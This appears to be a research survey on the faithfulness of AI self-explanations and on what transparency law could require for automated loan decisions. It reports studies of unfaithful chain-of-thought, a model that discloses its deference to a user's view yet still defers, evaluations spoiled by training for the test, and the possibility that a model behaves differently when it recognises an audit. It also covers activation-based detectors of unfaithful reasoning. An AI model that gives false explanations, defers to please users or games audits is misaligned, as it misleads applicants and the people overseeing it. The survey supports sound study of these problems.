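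When the models predicted people's incomes, their explanations misled more often if the two records differed in education or occupation, but not if they differed in sex, race or age. Concealment of social bias was therefore not the usual problem. Mayne and colleagues think the models mostly had trouble describing how they used the relevant facts.

More fundamentally, a high gain shows that an explanation is useful for prediction, which is only weak evidence that it reports what happened inside the model. Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanations with those of a model from another family that had given the same answer. The borrowed explanations still produced gains of 28.0% to 33.2%, compared with 30.2% to 35.9% for the models' own. They treat the difference, 1.7 to 4.3 points, as evidence that models have information about themselves that outsiders lack. But explanations of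 a different model's decision still produced about nine-tenths of the gain.

Karvonen and colleagues found no sign of self-knowledge in a related experiment. They trained two small models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect behaviour, and each learned to predict the other's as accurately as its own.

They also used prediction to test three tools that read activations, including the natural language autoencoders that some of the same researchers helped develop. An AI agent first looked for odd behaviour in ordinary conversations and found its causes by experiment. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random number function in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the agent renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". A second model then tried to predict the results of such experiments. It did no better with any of the three tools than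 by reading the conversation alone. The tools' outputs usually included both the cause and the behaviour, but the autoencoder's descriptions explicitly connected them for only 0.6% of the changes that affected the behaviour.

All these predictors were language models, which may notice things in an explanation that an applicant would miss. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) gave a similar task to people as well, and Mayne and colleagues describe its results as positive.

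### When measures of faithfulness conflict

For feature weights and lists of reasons, researchers have many competing measures of faithfulness. Shanklin and colleagues prove that three common ones can rank the same explanations in opposite orders:

- Infidelity is the error that the feature weights make in predicting how the score changes when the input changes. Lower is better.
- Sufficiency is how far the score falls when the model sees only the features that the explanation names. Lower is better.
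- Comprehensiveness is how far the score falls when those features are removed. Higher is better.

In their example, a model gives a case with four features a score of 20. Removing feature A alone costs 12 points, B costs 3, C costs 2 and D costs 1. Three explanations each put a different pair of features first:

| Features named | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | **0** | 19 | 14 |
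| B and C | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| C and D | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each explanation is best by one measure. The first exactly predicts the effect of every single change. Yet a model given only A and B produces a score of 1, because these features do little without C or D. Adding either C or D would raise the score to at least 18.

The measures disagree because they test different claims. "A and B were the main reasons" could mean that changing either would have the largest effect, that the two were enough to produce the result, or that they were necessary for it. According to Shanklin and colleagues, requiring an explanation to be faithful doesn't determine which of these it claims, so better measurement cannot settle the dispute. They propose choosing a measure based on what the explanation is meant to explain, what the rules require it to disclose, and what purpose the disclosure serves.

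They try this on the notices that American lenders send to refused applicants. A procedure developed by researchers at the bank Wells Fargo compares the refused applicant with a reference profile, which somebody has to choose. Because the notice explains why the lender refused instead of approving, the profile should be of someone the lender would approve. One example in the official interpretation of the rules is a comparison with applicants at or slightly above the passing score. The notice is also meant to show applicants where they fell short, which is another reason to choose a profile just above the passing score. The researchers allow such a profile, but their own illustration uses a much stronger one, at the favourable 75th percentile for every factor. A notice based on that profile could lead an applicant to fix something that was already good enough.

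Shanklin and colleagues' approach works less well for joint penalties, like the one for combining a short credit history with heavy card use, which their hypothetical notice left out. Splitting such a penalty between the factors at least avoids counting it twice, but they leave open whether a notice should split it. A regulator who adopted their approach would still have to make some decisions by fiat, though fewer than before.

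### Training models to explain themselves faithfully

Developers who want to train a model to give faithful explanations lack correct examples to train it on. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, made substitute examples by blanking out each word of a text in turn and noting which blank most reduced the model's confidence in its own answer. In "I hate waking up early", that word might be "hate". They then trained two sizes of the open model Tulu-2 to name that word when asked what had mattered most. An explanation passed their test if blanking out the named word changed the model's answer.

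On social media posts, the larger model's pass rate rose from 14.0% to 25.5%. In another version, the model had to change its own answer by changing one word of the post, and training raised its success rate from 30.3% to 59.5%. A few results got worse, and most explanations still failed. Even the examples made to train the larger model to name words passed only 30.4% of the time, presumably because one word seldom decides the answer.

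Doi and colleagues considered whether the models had merely learned a trick for passing the test. They point out that a model trained on social media posts named words such as "not" and "hate" when it classified such posts, but "Iraq" and "Google" when it classified news. So it hadn't memorised a list of words, but it could still have learned to pick whichever word usually matters for a given task, which an outsider could also do.

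Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, made simulatability itself the training goal. They planted a hint in a question, and a second model read the chain of thought and predicted what the answer would have been without the hint. When the prediction was wrong, the model under training rewrote its reasoning to state whether the hint had influenced it. They then trained the model to favor reasoning that led to correct predictions.

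In one question, someone had eaten their spouse's last doughnut, and the user hinted that this was fine. Before training, the model agreed without mentioning the user's opinion. After training, it argued that eating the doughnut was wrong, wrote that it would adjust its answer to the user's perspective, and still concluded that it was fine. The training made the model disclose its deference to the user but did not reduce it.

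With planted hints, training improved detection by about 35 points on a measure that combines hits and false alarms. On one set of logic questions, the share of influential hints that a reader model could detect rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. The gains were much smaller elsewhere:

| What the researchers tested | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hints in favour of an answer | 34% | 72% |
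| Hints against an answer | 53% | 57% |

These figures are for Qwen3-235B and use the same combined measure. When the altered questions were ordinary variations without hints, training improved predictions by only about 2 points. On two of the four datasets, even that improvement came from more predictable answers, not better reasoning. Training on hints also didn't improve the models' explanations on the ordinary variations. If a bank trained its model this way, the model's explanations might disclose the influence of a professor's opinion but still omit that of the postcode.

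### Does training for a test spoil it?

If a model mentions planted hints, that is some reason to think it mentions other influences too. But if it was trained on hints, it may have learned only to mention hints. In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three small models to do well on one test of written reasoning at a time, then gave them other tests to measure how far the training carried over.

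Across four tests that alter a model's reasoning, training for one test improved the result on another in 96 of 144 comparisons. But training a model so that a planted mistake would change its answer worsened its result in 8 of 12 cases on a test that only reworded the reasoning, where the answer should have stayed the same. Another kind of test removes the knowledge behind a reasoning step from the model's parameters and checks whether the answer changes. Training for this test helped more often, improving results on the other kinds of test in 47 of 55 comparisons.

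Training a model for a test makes the test less informative, though the model's improvement is often partly real. An evaluator can reduce the problem by keeping some tests out of training, as Hase and Potts did with half of their hints. The result also depends on who does the checking. When Karvonen and colleagues trained models to write open-ended explanations of their own behaviour, the explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones with confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

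Checks of specific claims, such as rerunning the model with €4,000 more income, are harder to undermine. If the decision changes as the letter said, the claim is true regardless of how the developer trained the model to write letters. The bank can still choose which true claim to make, and a model built to recognise test cases could behave differently in an audit.

### Looking for unfaithful reasoning in activations

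A detector that reads a model's activations might catch unfaithful reasoning even when it sounds convincing. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes one called VERITAS, which translates the activations at each layer into the words they make the model more likely to write. The researchers compared activations for faithful and unfaithful chains of thought about the same questions, and collected words that marked the difference, such as "provided" and "assess". For a new chain, VERITAS measures how closely the activations match these words at each layer and at five stages of the text. A simple statistical formula then classifies the chain as faithful or unfaithful.

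The researchers report balanced accuracy, the average of the detector's accuracy on faithful chains and on unfaithful ones, so guessing scores 0.5. VERITAS averaged 0.74 over five datasets and two models, with results between 0.62 and 0.88. Small language models that judged the text alone averaged 0.54. The detector kept about 90% of its performance on a new dataset without retraining.

An accuracy of 0.74 is too low to decide whether a particular letter is false, but the detector could help an auditor choose which letters to examine. It is less certain what the detector has learned. It needs labelled examples, and in four of the datasets the labels were experts' judgements of the chains. Jacovi and Goldberg's objection applies here, since experts can't see a model's reasons either. In the fifth dataset, a chain counted as faithful if it mentioned the model's reliance on a hint.

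The activations also came from two small open models, which Wang and colleagues ran on finished chains written mostly by other models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. VERITAS may therefore be detecting signs of unfaithfulness in the text that affect a small model's activations. That could be useful, but it isn't evidence of how the original model reached its answer.

### Who can run which test

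| Who | Tests they could run | What they need from the deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Affected person | Check the stated facts, compare letters with other people, try a few changes to their own data | Their data and score, and a way to query the model without making a new application |
| Outside auditor | Rerun altered cases, measure simulatability, look for influences that letters omit | Many queries to the model actually in use, realistic records, and a large sample of decisions with their explanations |
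| Regulator | All of these, and tests that read activations or change parameters | The model itself, its settings, and records of what it received and produced |

A person who has only a letter explaining the decision can do very little to check it. Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, compare a remote AI service to a nightclub bouncer, who can turn a guest away because of their ethnicity and blame their shoes. They prove that a user cannot verify one explanation from such a service on its own, by constructing an attack that hides the discriminatory features. Lying is riskier when users can compare several answers. If the next guest gets in wearing the same shoes, the first has grounds for a complaint. The court-appointed expert in Vienna wanted CK to have other people's scores for a similar reason.

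A person who could query the model could also test the letter's claims directly. They would have to do this outside the normal application process, because entering a false income in a real loan application could be fraud. If the decision comes from a language model, they would also have to run each version of the application several times.

The cost of testing is no longer much of an obstacle for an outside auditor. In Karvonen and colleagues' experiments, an AI agent ran 5 to 15 altered versions of a prompt, normally with 30 responses to each, and a complete investigation cost about $1 to $2. They point out that anyone who can query a model can run such an experiment directly and doesn't need an explanation to predict the result. But the bank controls access to its model, and an auditor also needs some assurance that the version offered for testing is the one that makes the decisions. The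 method is also limited to causes that an edit can isolate, so it would be hard to use it to show whether a model behaved well because it treated the prompt as a possible test, with no sign of this in its output.

A regulator has the legal power to ask for more, but the bank may not have it. A bank that rents a language model over the internet sees only text, not parameters or activations, so the regulator has to get those from the provider. The bank can supply the application file, the instructions it gave the model, and the full output. It also needs to record the exact model version it used. If the provider has withdrawn that version and kept no copy, nobody can rerun the decision.

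## Does a readable but inexact explanation help the person who receives it?

Someone who cannot rerun the bank's model has to judge an explanation by how it reads. If people could spot bad explanations that way, an inexact letter would do little harm, because they would give it less weight. Researchers have tested whether people can spot them, first with simplified rules and formulas and more recently with text written by language models.

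### Trusting a discriminatory model

In the United States, a judge decides whether to release an arrested defendant before trial. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) asked 47 law students which of 37 facts about a defendant a model for this task should use. The students objected most to race and gender, and the facts they most wanted it to use were earlier time in jail and missed court dates. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender but ignored jail time and missed court dates. They showed each of 41 of the students either the model's actual rules or one of three simplified sets of rules, and asked whether the student would trust the model enough to deploy it.

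| What the students saw | Agreement rate | Would deploy the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model's actual rules | 100% | 9.1% |
| Simplified rules with race, gender, jail and missed court dates | 98.9% | 10% |
| Simplified rules with none of these four facts | 97.3% | 70% |
| Simplified rules with jail and missed court dates, but not race or gender | 98.2% | 88% |

Only about ten students saw each version, so the percentages are rough, but the differences are very large. The students had also read a warning that the rules showed correlations, not causes. Rules without race and gender could still match the model because other facts in the records correlate with race and gender.

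Six more students could explore the model by asking for different sets of simplified rules, and only one of them trusted it. The same simplification method had reassured readers when the researchers chose what to leave out, but letting these students choose made most of them suspicious.

### Seeing the formula and missing the mistake

Readers can overlook errors even when an explanation is exact, as Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues found in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018). In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. They all saw the same apartments and predictions. The model used either two or eight facts about each apartment, and only some participants saw its formula.

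People who saw the two-fact formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict. But they did not follow its predictions more closely than other participants did on ordinary apartments, even though most would have done better if they had. The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, so the model badly overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who could not. The researchers found the same result when they repeated the experiment with lower prices.

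The researchers suspected that the formula gave people too much to look at. When they added a note pointing out that an apartment was unusual, the difference almost disappeared. People who saw the formula also corrected the model better when they had to write down their own estimate before seeing its prediction. A loan officer might likewise catch more of a model's errors by reading the file before looking at the score and the explanation.

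These experiments are some years old and use simple models, but they show that an explanation can help people predict what a model will do without helping them notice when it is wrong.

### Good arguments for wrong answers

A language model can write a fluent explanation for almost any answer. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite three studies as evidence that models' explanations of their own answers persuade people even when the answers are wrong. The studies tested something slightly different, because in each one the researchers picked the answer and told a model to argue for it.

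In *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful*, Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024) had language models argue for the second-best answer to each of 500 commonsense questions. For a question about what the government sometimes has too much of, the wrong answer was "trouble" instead of "control". Online raters scored how convincing the wrong answer was, from 1 to 5, before and after reading a model's argument for it. GPT-4's arguments raised the average score from 2.96 to 3.53, while those by Claude and GPT-3.5 raised it by only 0.06 and 0.10. However, the raters' starting scores for the same answers ranged from 2.96 to 3.74, a larger difference than any model's arguments produced. The study also did not test arguments for right answers, so it can't show whether people respond to those differently.

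In *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025), Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues did include right answers. They took 100 commonsense questions, each with its right answer and one wrong answer, and had GPT-4o argue for and against each answer. They collected 3,000 ratings of how plausible the answers were, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). The averages below combine their two sets of 50 questions.

| What the raters read | Right answer | Wrong answer | Difference |
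|---|---|---|---|
| No argument | 4.2 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| Argument for the answer | 3.9 | 2.8 | 1.0 |
| Argument against the answer | 3.0 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| Both arguments | 3.5 | 2.3 | 1.2 |

Every kind of argument made right and wrong answers harder to tell apart. Even arguing for a right answer made it seem less plausible. Palta and colleagues suggest that arguing for an obvious answer makes readers wonder whether it is obvious. The ratings without arguments came from different people in an earlier study, but they covered the same questions and used the same scale.

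Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, gave 205 people 40 exam-style questions each, with an AI's answer and a short explanation. Ten answers were right and 30 were wrong. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and indicated what it depended on. They named the explanation in about 65% of cases, and in those cases their average trust was nearly the same for right answers (4.59) and wrong ones (4.53). When they relied on their own knowledge, it was 5.76 for right answers and 4.47 for wrong ones. The researchers had removed the least trustworthy-sounding explanations beforehand, so the results apply to convincing explanations rather than typical ones.

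These results don't directly measure the effect of unfaithful explanations, because an explanation can faithfully describe the bad reasoning behind a model's wrong answer, and a bank can give a false reason for a justified refusal. But the results suggest which errors an applicant will catch. She knows her own income and debts, so she may notice if the letter gets them wrong. She doesn't know how the model weighs them, so she has only the explanation to rely on for that.

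### Real answers and the model's own reasoning

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) came closer to ordinary use by testing a model's actual answers. Its 125 participants, who had a high-school education, saw eight answers by DeepSeek R1 to questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Four of the answers were wrong. Participants earned 25 cents each time they correctly judged whether an answer was right. They also rated whether the explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer.

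| What participants saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Rated the explanation helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | – |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 56.5% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 64.0% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% | 72.4% |

The last column shows that participants were most likely to say they understood how the AI had reached its answer after reading an argument that a different model had written afterwards, and least likely after reading the reasoning DeepSeek R1 itself had written. This is the most troubling result for transparency law, because a bank that surveyed its customers about which letters best explained its decisions could end up choosing the ones with the least connection to the model.

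Participants judged 60.4% of the answers correctly with either the full reasoning or the two-sided arguments, compared with 53.8% when they saw no explanation. These figures don't quite support Palod and colleagues' conclusion that only the two-sided arguments helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. The harm from one-sided arguments is also uncertain. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the increase from 54.2% to 58.0% amounts to about four judgments.

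Two-sided arguments helped here but not in the study by Palta and colleagues, probably because the readers differed in what they already knew. People already know the answers to most commonsense questions, so more arguments can only confuse them. Few of the participants here could solve the exam questions, so they learned something new from an objection. An applicant who reads about a credit model is in much the same position as these participants.

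### How legal experts judged explanations of a refused loan

In State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues' *The explanation dialogues* (2025), legal experts judged whether explanations of a refused loan would let the customer use their GDPR rights. Nine experts completed a questionnaire, and the researchers held six follow-up interviews. The experts answered as if they were the bank's legal adviser. Each saw up to three of four kinds of explanation. All the explanations were truthful, so any faults the experts found were not due to dishonesty by the bank.

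| Explanation | Experts who judged it | Enough to contest the refusal? | Enough to check that it was lawful and fair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP chart for the model as a whole | 9 | no | no |
| SHAP chart for this customer | 8 | evenly divided | mostly no |
| Counterfactuals | 6 | yes, by a small majority | mostly no |
| A rule for the refusal and one for a different result | 4 | half no, half unsure | divided |

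Even the lawyers found the explanations hard to follow, and several wanted plain text instead of charts. One expert suspected that the chart for the whole model was misleading, because it seemed to suggest that customers could improve their chances by moving money from savings to a current account.

The counterfactuals divided the experts. One wrote that they seemed "great to make a customer happy", since the customer learns what to improve before applying again, but could not see how they would help anyone assess the risk of discrimination. Another pointed out that customers could use them to check whether the bank had entered their data correctly. Even an accurate explanation can therefore be good for one purpose and nearly useless for another.

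Four to nine experts judged each explanation, so the table records informed opinions rather than measurements. They also had to guess what an average customer would understand.

### False models that still explain

Science routinely relies on inexact explanations, even though they look dangerous in the experiments. The ideal gas law assumes that molecules take up no space and don't attract each other. This is false of every real gas, yet the law explains why a sealed can bursts in a fire. The philosopher Catherine Elgin argues that such idealisations give real understanding although they are not true, and in 2022 Will Fleisher applied the idea to simplified models of AI systems.

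Cardiff University's *AI regulation and the right to meaningful explanation. Pt 2* (2024) gives the example of a driver who says that the engine died because they forgot to press the clutch. This explanation leaves out nearly all the mechanics, but it is still good because it identifies the right point of intervention, meaning the change that would have led to a different result. Similarly, if more work experience would have moved a job application up the ranking, the lack of it explains the low rank. Listing which artificial neurons sent signals to which others would add nothing that the applicant could use.

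Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026), who interviewed six nursing staff and six AI experts, make a more ambitious proposal in *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*. They want language models to answer the question "Why does this make sense?" alongside technical explanations that answer "How did the algorithm decide?" If a system recommends a different dose of a drug, staff learn little from being told that age contributed +0.12 and blood pressure −0.08. They need to know how the dose fits the patient's condition and the usual treatment.

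A readable but inexact explanation can help when a system recommends a dose, because the nurse or doctor still has to decide. If the medical reasons it gives are sound, the dose may be right even if the system arrived at it another way. A refused applicant, however, is asking about a decision the bank has already made. A good reason for refusing people like her does not show that the bank refused her for that reason.

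The comparison with the gas law also has limits. An idealisation often misstates some details as well as leaving others out. Physicists can tolerate the misstatements because they know when the law fails, for example at very high pressure. An applicant whose refusal letter gives only "low income" as the reason isn't told when that simplification fails, so she can't know whether it fails in her case.

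What a simplification may omit therefore depends on the reader's purpose, as the Cardiff article accepts. The gas law leaves out the attraction between molecules. Where that attraction matters, the law might suggest that cooling a gas would have prevented an explosion when it would not have. The omission is harmful because it misleads the reader about which intervention would have worked. But applicants have different purposes, and sometimes several at once. Leaving out a small deduction for the postcode is harmless if an applicant only wants to know how much more she must earn, but it hides the information she needs if she wants to know whether the bank disadvantages her neighbourhood.

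A bank that simplifies an explanation may gain a good deal by leaving out a factor that would invite a complaint, whereas a physicist has nothing to gain by hiding the attraction between molecules from an engineer. Lakkaraju and Bastani's law students could not tell from the simplified rules that race had been left out. The case for idealisation shows that an explanation need not include everything. It does not justify naming a cause that made no difference, and it gives little reassurance when the bank alone decides which causes are unimportant.

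### Human deciders rationalise too

John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that critics hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. A loan officer can be sincerely wrong about why they refused a loan, just as the shoppers were about why they chose their stockings. The bank would normally pass on the officer's explanation, and nobody would ask for evidence of what happened in the officer's brain.

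This is a good argument against demanding a description of every computation, which no applicant needs from an officer or a model. But it doesn't make a false reason acceptable. If an officer refuses an applicant because of her religion and writes that her debts are too high, she is wronged even if the officer believes what they wrote.

People accept more uncertainty about human reasons partly because they have no choice. The officer cannot read the file again with only the religion changed and no memory of the first reading. A bank can do this with a model, and can repeat it many times if the model's answers vary. Researchers test human deciders by sending employers matched applications, but those tests reveal a pattern across many decisions and cannot explain a single refusal. It is reasonable to expect better explanations of a model's decisions when they are easy to get.

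A flaw in a model affects every application the model receives, while one officer's odd habits affect only that officer's customers, who may get a different decision from another officer.

The charge of a double standard is strongest where a person and a model decide together. If the law required the bank to prove that its explanation of the model's score was faithful, but accepted the loan officer's word for everything else, the bank could attribute the awkward part of any refusal to the officer's judgment. The remedy is to check human reasons more carefully where possible, for example by comparing the officer's decisions on similar files, rather than to relax the standard for the model.

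### What the applicant wants to do

Suppose a bank's model refused a woman credit because she has both a short credit history and heavy credit card use. The bank can write to her that the reason was her low income, which is readable but false. Or it can send her the data it used and a print-out of the model's 250 decision trees, which is faithful but far too complicated for her. Which explanation is worse depends on what she wants to use it for.

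If she wants to contest the refusal, the false letter is worse than the print-out because it leads her to dispute the wrong reason. She may collect payslips to prove she earns more than the bank thinks, and the bank can accept every one of them and still refuse. The letter may even convince her there is nothing to contest. The print-out doesn't help her write an objection, but it doesn't mislead her either, and she can still ask for a person to review the decision. One of State and colleagues' experts thought customers could contest a decision even without understanding the explanation, because they would know where to inquire further. That is optimistic for a print-out of 250 trees, but a false letter gives her no such starting point.

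Correcting data requires even less understanding of the model. Suppose the heavy card use is a mistake, and the €9,000 balance in her file belongs to someone with the same name. She can recognise this from a list of the data the bank used, even if she can't follow any of the model's trees. She has a right to a copy of her data in any case, but people tend to check what they believe mattered, so the letter about income would draw her attention away from the error. An unreadable explanation becomes a serious problem only if the data are unreadable too, for example if the balance appears as a code and a decimal fraction.

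Readability matters most when she wants to know what to change. She can do nothing with the print-out, but a roughly correct letter would help her. If the bank told her to reduce her card balance to €1,000 when €1,200 would have been enough, she would pay off €200 more than necessary and get the loan, provided the bank's model and the rest of her circumstances stayed the same. She can therefore tolerate an error in the amount, but not an error about which factor to change. If the letter wrongly gave her income as the reason, she might take a second job for a year and be refused again. Even a completely accurate letter can be useless if she can't act on it. An example in the Cardiff article is doubling the down payment on a house, which some people could arrange with a phone call but most could not manage at all.

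A false letter is close to the worst thing she could receive if she wants to detect discrimination. A lender hiding discrimination would choose a respectable reason like income, and the experiment with the law students suggests that readers would find it reassuring. Even a true and readable letter often isn't enough, because discrimination usually shows only when someone compares her case with others. The print-out would at least show whether the model uses gender directly. If the model uses something that correlates with gender, an expert would also need other applicants' records.

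An unreadable print-out mainly slows an auditor down, because an auditor has the time and training to study it or can run the model instead. False letters can't deceive an auditor who has the model, and they are evidence that the bank is breaking its duty to explain. But an auditor who receives only letters or simplified rules may, like the law students, approve a model they would otherwise have rejected.

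### Reading the record through an expert

For most of these purposes, the print-out is useful only if someone else interprets it for her. But an expert can use it to explain the real reason to her even months later, which no one could do from the false letter because it doesn't contain that reason.

The expert's version will also leave things out, but the expert works for the applicant and can ask what she wants to do before deciding what matters. If she suspects discrimination, the expert can look for it first, even if it lowered her score by only a few points. This answers the objection that the bank chooses what to omit, provided the record is complete. The record has to include her data, the version of the model used in her case, and enough detail to reproduce the score.

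Most refused applicants will never consult an expert, because a plausible letter gives them no reason to. CK became suspicious only because the agency's score did not fit the refusal. Few people would pay for a day of an expert's time over a €10 phone contract like hers, although they might over a mortgage. A consumer organisation could spread the cost by examining one lender's model on behalf of many customers, which would also give it other cases to compare. Timing matters too, because a late explanation may still help a mortgage applicant correct her file or claim compensation, but it won't get her a flat that someone else has already bought.

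When a language model makes the decision, the expert may not be able to interpret the record either. The model's written reasoning can omit what influenced it, and attempts to trace its internal computation often give no clear answer. The bank could then help the expert most by providing access to the same version of the model, so that the expert can change one fact at a time in the applicant's file and see how often the decision changes.

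## What could a transparency rule require instead?

EU law requires explanations to be both faithful and comprehensible, but the bank still chooses the model, the method of explaining it and the wording of the letter. A legislator could narrow that choice by restricting which models banks may use, requiring a full record behind each letter, making banks publish how often their summaries are wrong, or regulating the reasons banks give, as the United States does. It could also rely less on explanations and more on testing the decisions.

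### Allow only models that people can read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that high-stakes decisions should come from models that people can understand without a separate explanation. She reasons that if a separate explanation matched a complex model in every case, it could replace the model. If it doesn't, it is wrong about some people, and a reader can't tell whether she is one of them. A scorecard or a short list of rules avoids this problem because a bank, for example, can show an applicant the model itself.

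Rudin proposes two possible mandates. The stronger would forbid a black box for certain high-stakes decisions whenever a readable model performs equally well. The weaker would require any organisation that introduces a black box to report how accurate readable models are at the same task. The organisation would then have to try readable models, and everybody could see how much accuracy the black box added.

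Rudin's main example is COMPAS, the program that American courts use to predict reoffending. A computer-generated list of three rules predicts about as well as COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. COMPAS needs over 130 entries per person, so if clerks get 1% of them wrong, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one mistake. The list treats young men and young women differently, which is a flaw, but anyone who reads it can see that and object.

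Matching COMPAS is weaker evidence than it seems, because experts designed COMPAS by hand rather than training it on data. Rudin adds that standard machine-learning models also predict reoffending no better than readable ones. Results for other tasks are mixed. *XNNTab* (2025) compares models on seven datasets, using a score from 0 to 1 that reflects both missed cases and false alarms. The better of two traditional readable models came within 0.05 of the best black box on five datasets, but fell short by 0.10 and 0.19 on the other two. The paper's own method, a neural network that it classes as fully interpretable, almost closed the larger gap, although an applicant might not find it readable.

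A law could not name one best readable method. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tested 16 readable methods on 216 datasets and found no stable ranking for tasks that sort cases into classes, such as "approve" and "refuse". Each bank would therefore have to try several methods on its own data.

Zhang (2025), in *Optimal Comprehensible Targeting*, measured the profit lost by using a readable rule. A shop had mailed a $10 coupon to a random half of 176,961 households. Zhang used the results to train a neural network to choose who should get a coupon, and also searched for the most profitable rule that fits in one sentence. That rule selected customers who had bought a lot at Christmas but not in spring over the past two years, or who had spent little during the previous year's holiday promotion.

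| Who gets a coupon | Expected profit per customer |
|---|---|
| Customers chosen by the neural network | $3.03 |
| Customers who fit the one-sentence rule | $2.80 |
| Customers who fit a sentence that summarises the network | $2.59 |
| Everyone | $2.42 |

The readable one-sentence rule cost the shop 23 cents per customer, or about 7.5% of its profit. When the rule had more than three conditions, the difference between it and the network was no longer statistically significant. A rule learned directly from the data also earned more than one that imitated the network, so a company that wants a readable rule should not build a black box first and then simplify it.

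The 7.5% figure comes from one coupon campaign and is a poor guide to loans, where a wrong decision costs far more. The network and the sentence agreed on 75.9% of customers, but mostly on whom to leave out. Only about a third of the customers the network chose also fitted the sentence. A bank that switched to a readable model would probably also refuse a partly different set of people.

Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, make the best case against a general ban on complex models. They built a credit model from over 500 facts about each of more than 200,000 American borrowers, then compared rules a regulator could impose. Two of the rules let the lender use a complex model only if a short description of it meets the regulator's demands.

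| Rule for the lender | How much more often it approves non-minority applicants (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| No restriction | 4.5 |
| Only a simple model with a few variables | 3.5 |
| Complex model, with a description of its overall behaviour | 0.9 |
| Complex model, with a description aimed at differences between groups | close to 0 |

The simple model also predicted repayment considerably worse. But it was a linear regression, so the experiment does not rule out that other readable models could predict better. The descriptions help a regulator steer the lender, but an applicant can't learn from them why the lender refused her.

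Some European banks may already work under a similar restriction. For *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2025), Evite, Svetlova and Bucur interviewed 20 finance professionals. Two at the same bank said that European supervisors do not allow neural networks or complex tree models for decisions. The paper also cites a study of credit scoring in which some readable models performed very well with few drawbacks.

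No language model is simple enough to serve as its own explanation. A bank could still use one to extract facts from documents, such as the monthly rent from a lease, and then use a scorecard to make the decision. Anyone could check the extracted rent against the lease. If the bank instead had the language model rate each applicant's "reliability" from 1 to 5, the scorecard would add up judgments that nobody could explain.

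### Back each short letter with a full record

A law can also permit complex models but require two explanations: brief reasons for the applicant and a full record for an authority or court. Nannini's *Habemus a Right to an Explanation* traces this idea to the legal scholar Margot Kaminski, who argued in 2019 that the GDPR already gives individuals meaningful information and gives regulators and outside experts deeper access. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi read the GDPR more narrowly, as entitling individuals only to general information about how a system works. That reading has been hard to maintain since the ruling in CK's case.

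Requiring both a record and a letter does not prevent false letters if nobody compares the two. The law would also have to require that the letter's reasons be derived from the record by a fixed procedure, so that the same record always produces the same reasons. For the scorecard that deducted 9, 6, 5 and 4 points for facts such as the applicant's postcode, and 3 for being a woman, the procedure might be to name the largest deductions until they cover 80% of the points lost, and always to name any deduction for a protected characteristic. The letter would then have to list all five deductions. A computer could check this instantly and would reject a letter that mentioned only her income.

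Storing the facts a model uses costs little. The 87 facts that a model like the fraud detector uses for each application take up less than a kilobyte, so a million applications would fit on a memory stick. Keeping every old version of the model working and paying officials to check both cost more.

Nannini reports warnings that regulators may lack the expertise to examine complex systems and that their resources differ between EU countries. But checking a derivation doesn't require understanding the model. An official could rerun the procedure for a thousand random letters a year and count the mismatches. Choosing the procedure is harder. If the bank chose SHAP with a convenient reference group, every letter would be derivable and could still mislead, so the authority has to set the procedure itself.

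Banks already divide explanations this way. An interviewee who certifies AI systems told Evite and colleagues that a customer might hear "no, because your balance is too low", while developers and auditors get more technical accounts of the earlier steps. Other interviewees use language models to turn Shapley values into ordinary sentences, and one warned that such text may have little to do with the actual input. A bank with a duty of derivability would do better to insert the values into fixed sentences.

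If a language model makes the decision, the record contains no list of deductions, so the procedure has to be an experiment. For example, the bank could change one fact at a time, run each version of the file 50 times, and name the facts that most often changed the decision. An authority could then repeat the experiment on the same version of the model.

### State how often the short version is wrong

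Rao's proposal that rules state how much error they allow suggests another duty, to disclose the error itself. A bank that publishes a short summary of its model would also have to publish how often, and for whom, the summary departs from the model. This would not conflict with Rao's impossibility theorem, because the rule would allow some error and require the bank to report how much.

The bank whose summary left out the postcode could truthfully have reported that the summary matched the model's decisions 96% of the time. A useful rule would also make the bank report the rate for refused applicants and identify any group for whom the summary is usually wrong. Blattner and colleagues' results support this focus on specific groups. The description that preserved the most information about the model on average left a gap in approvals, and a targeted description almost removed that gap.

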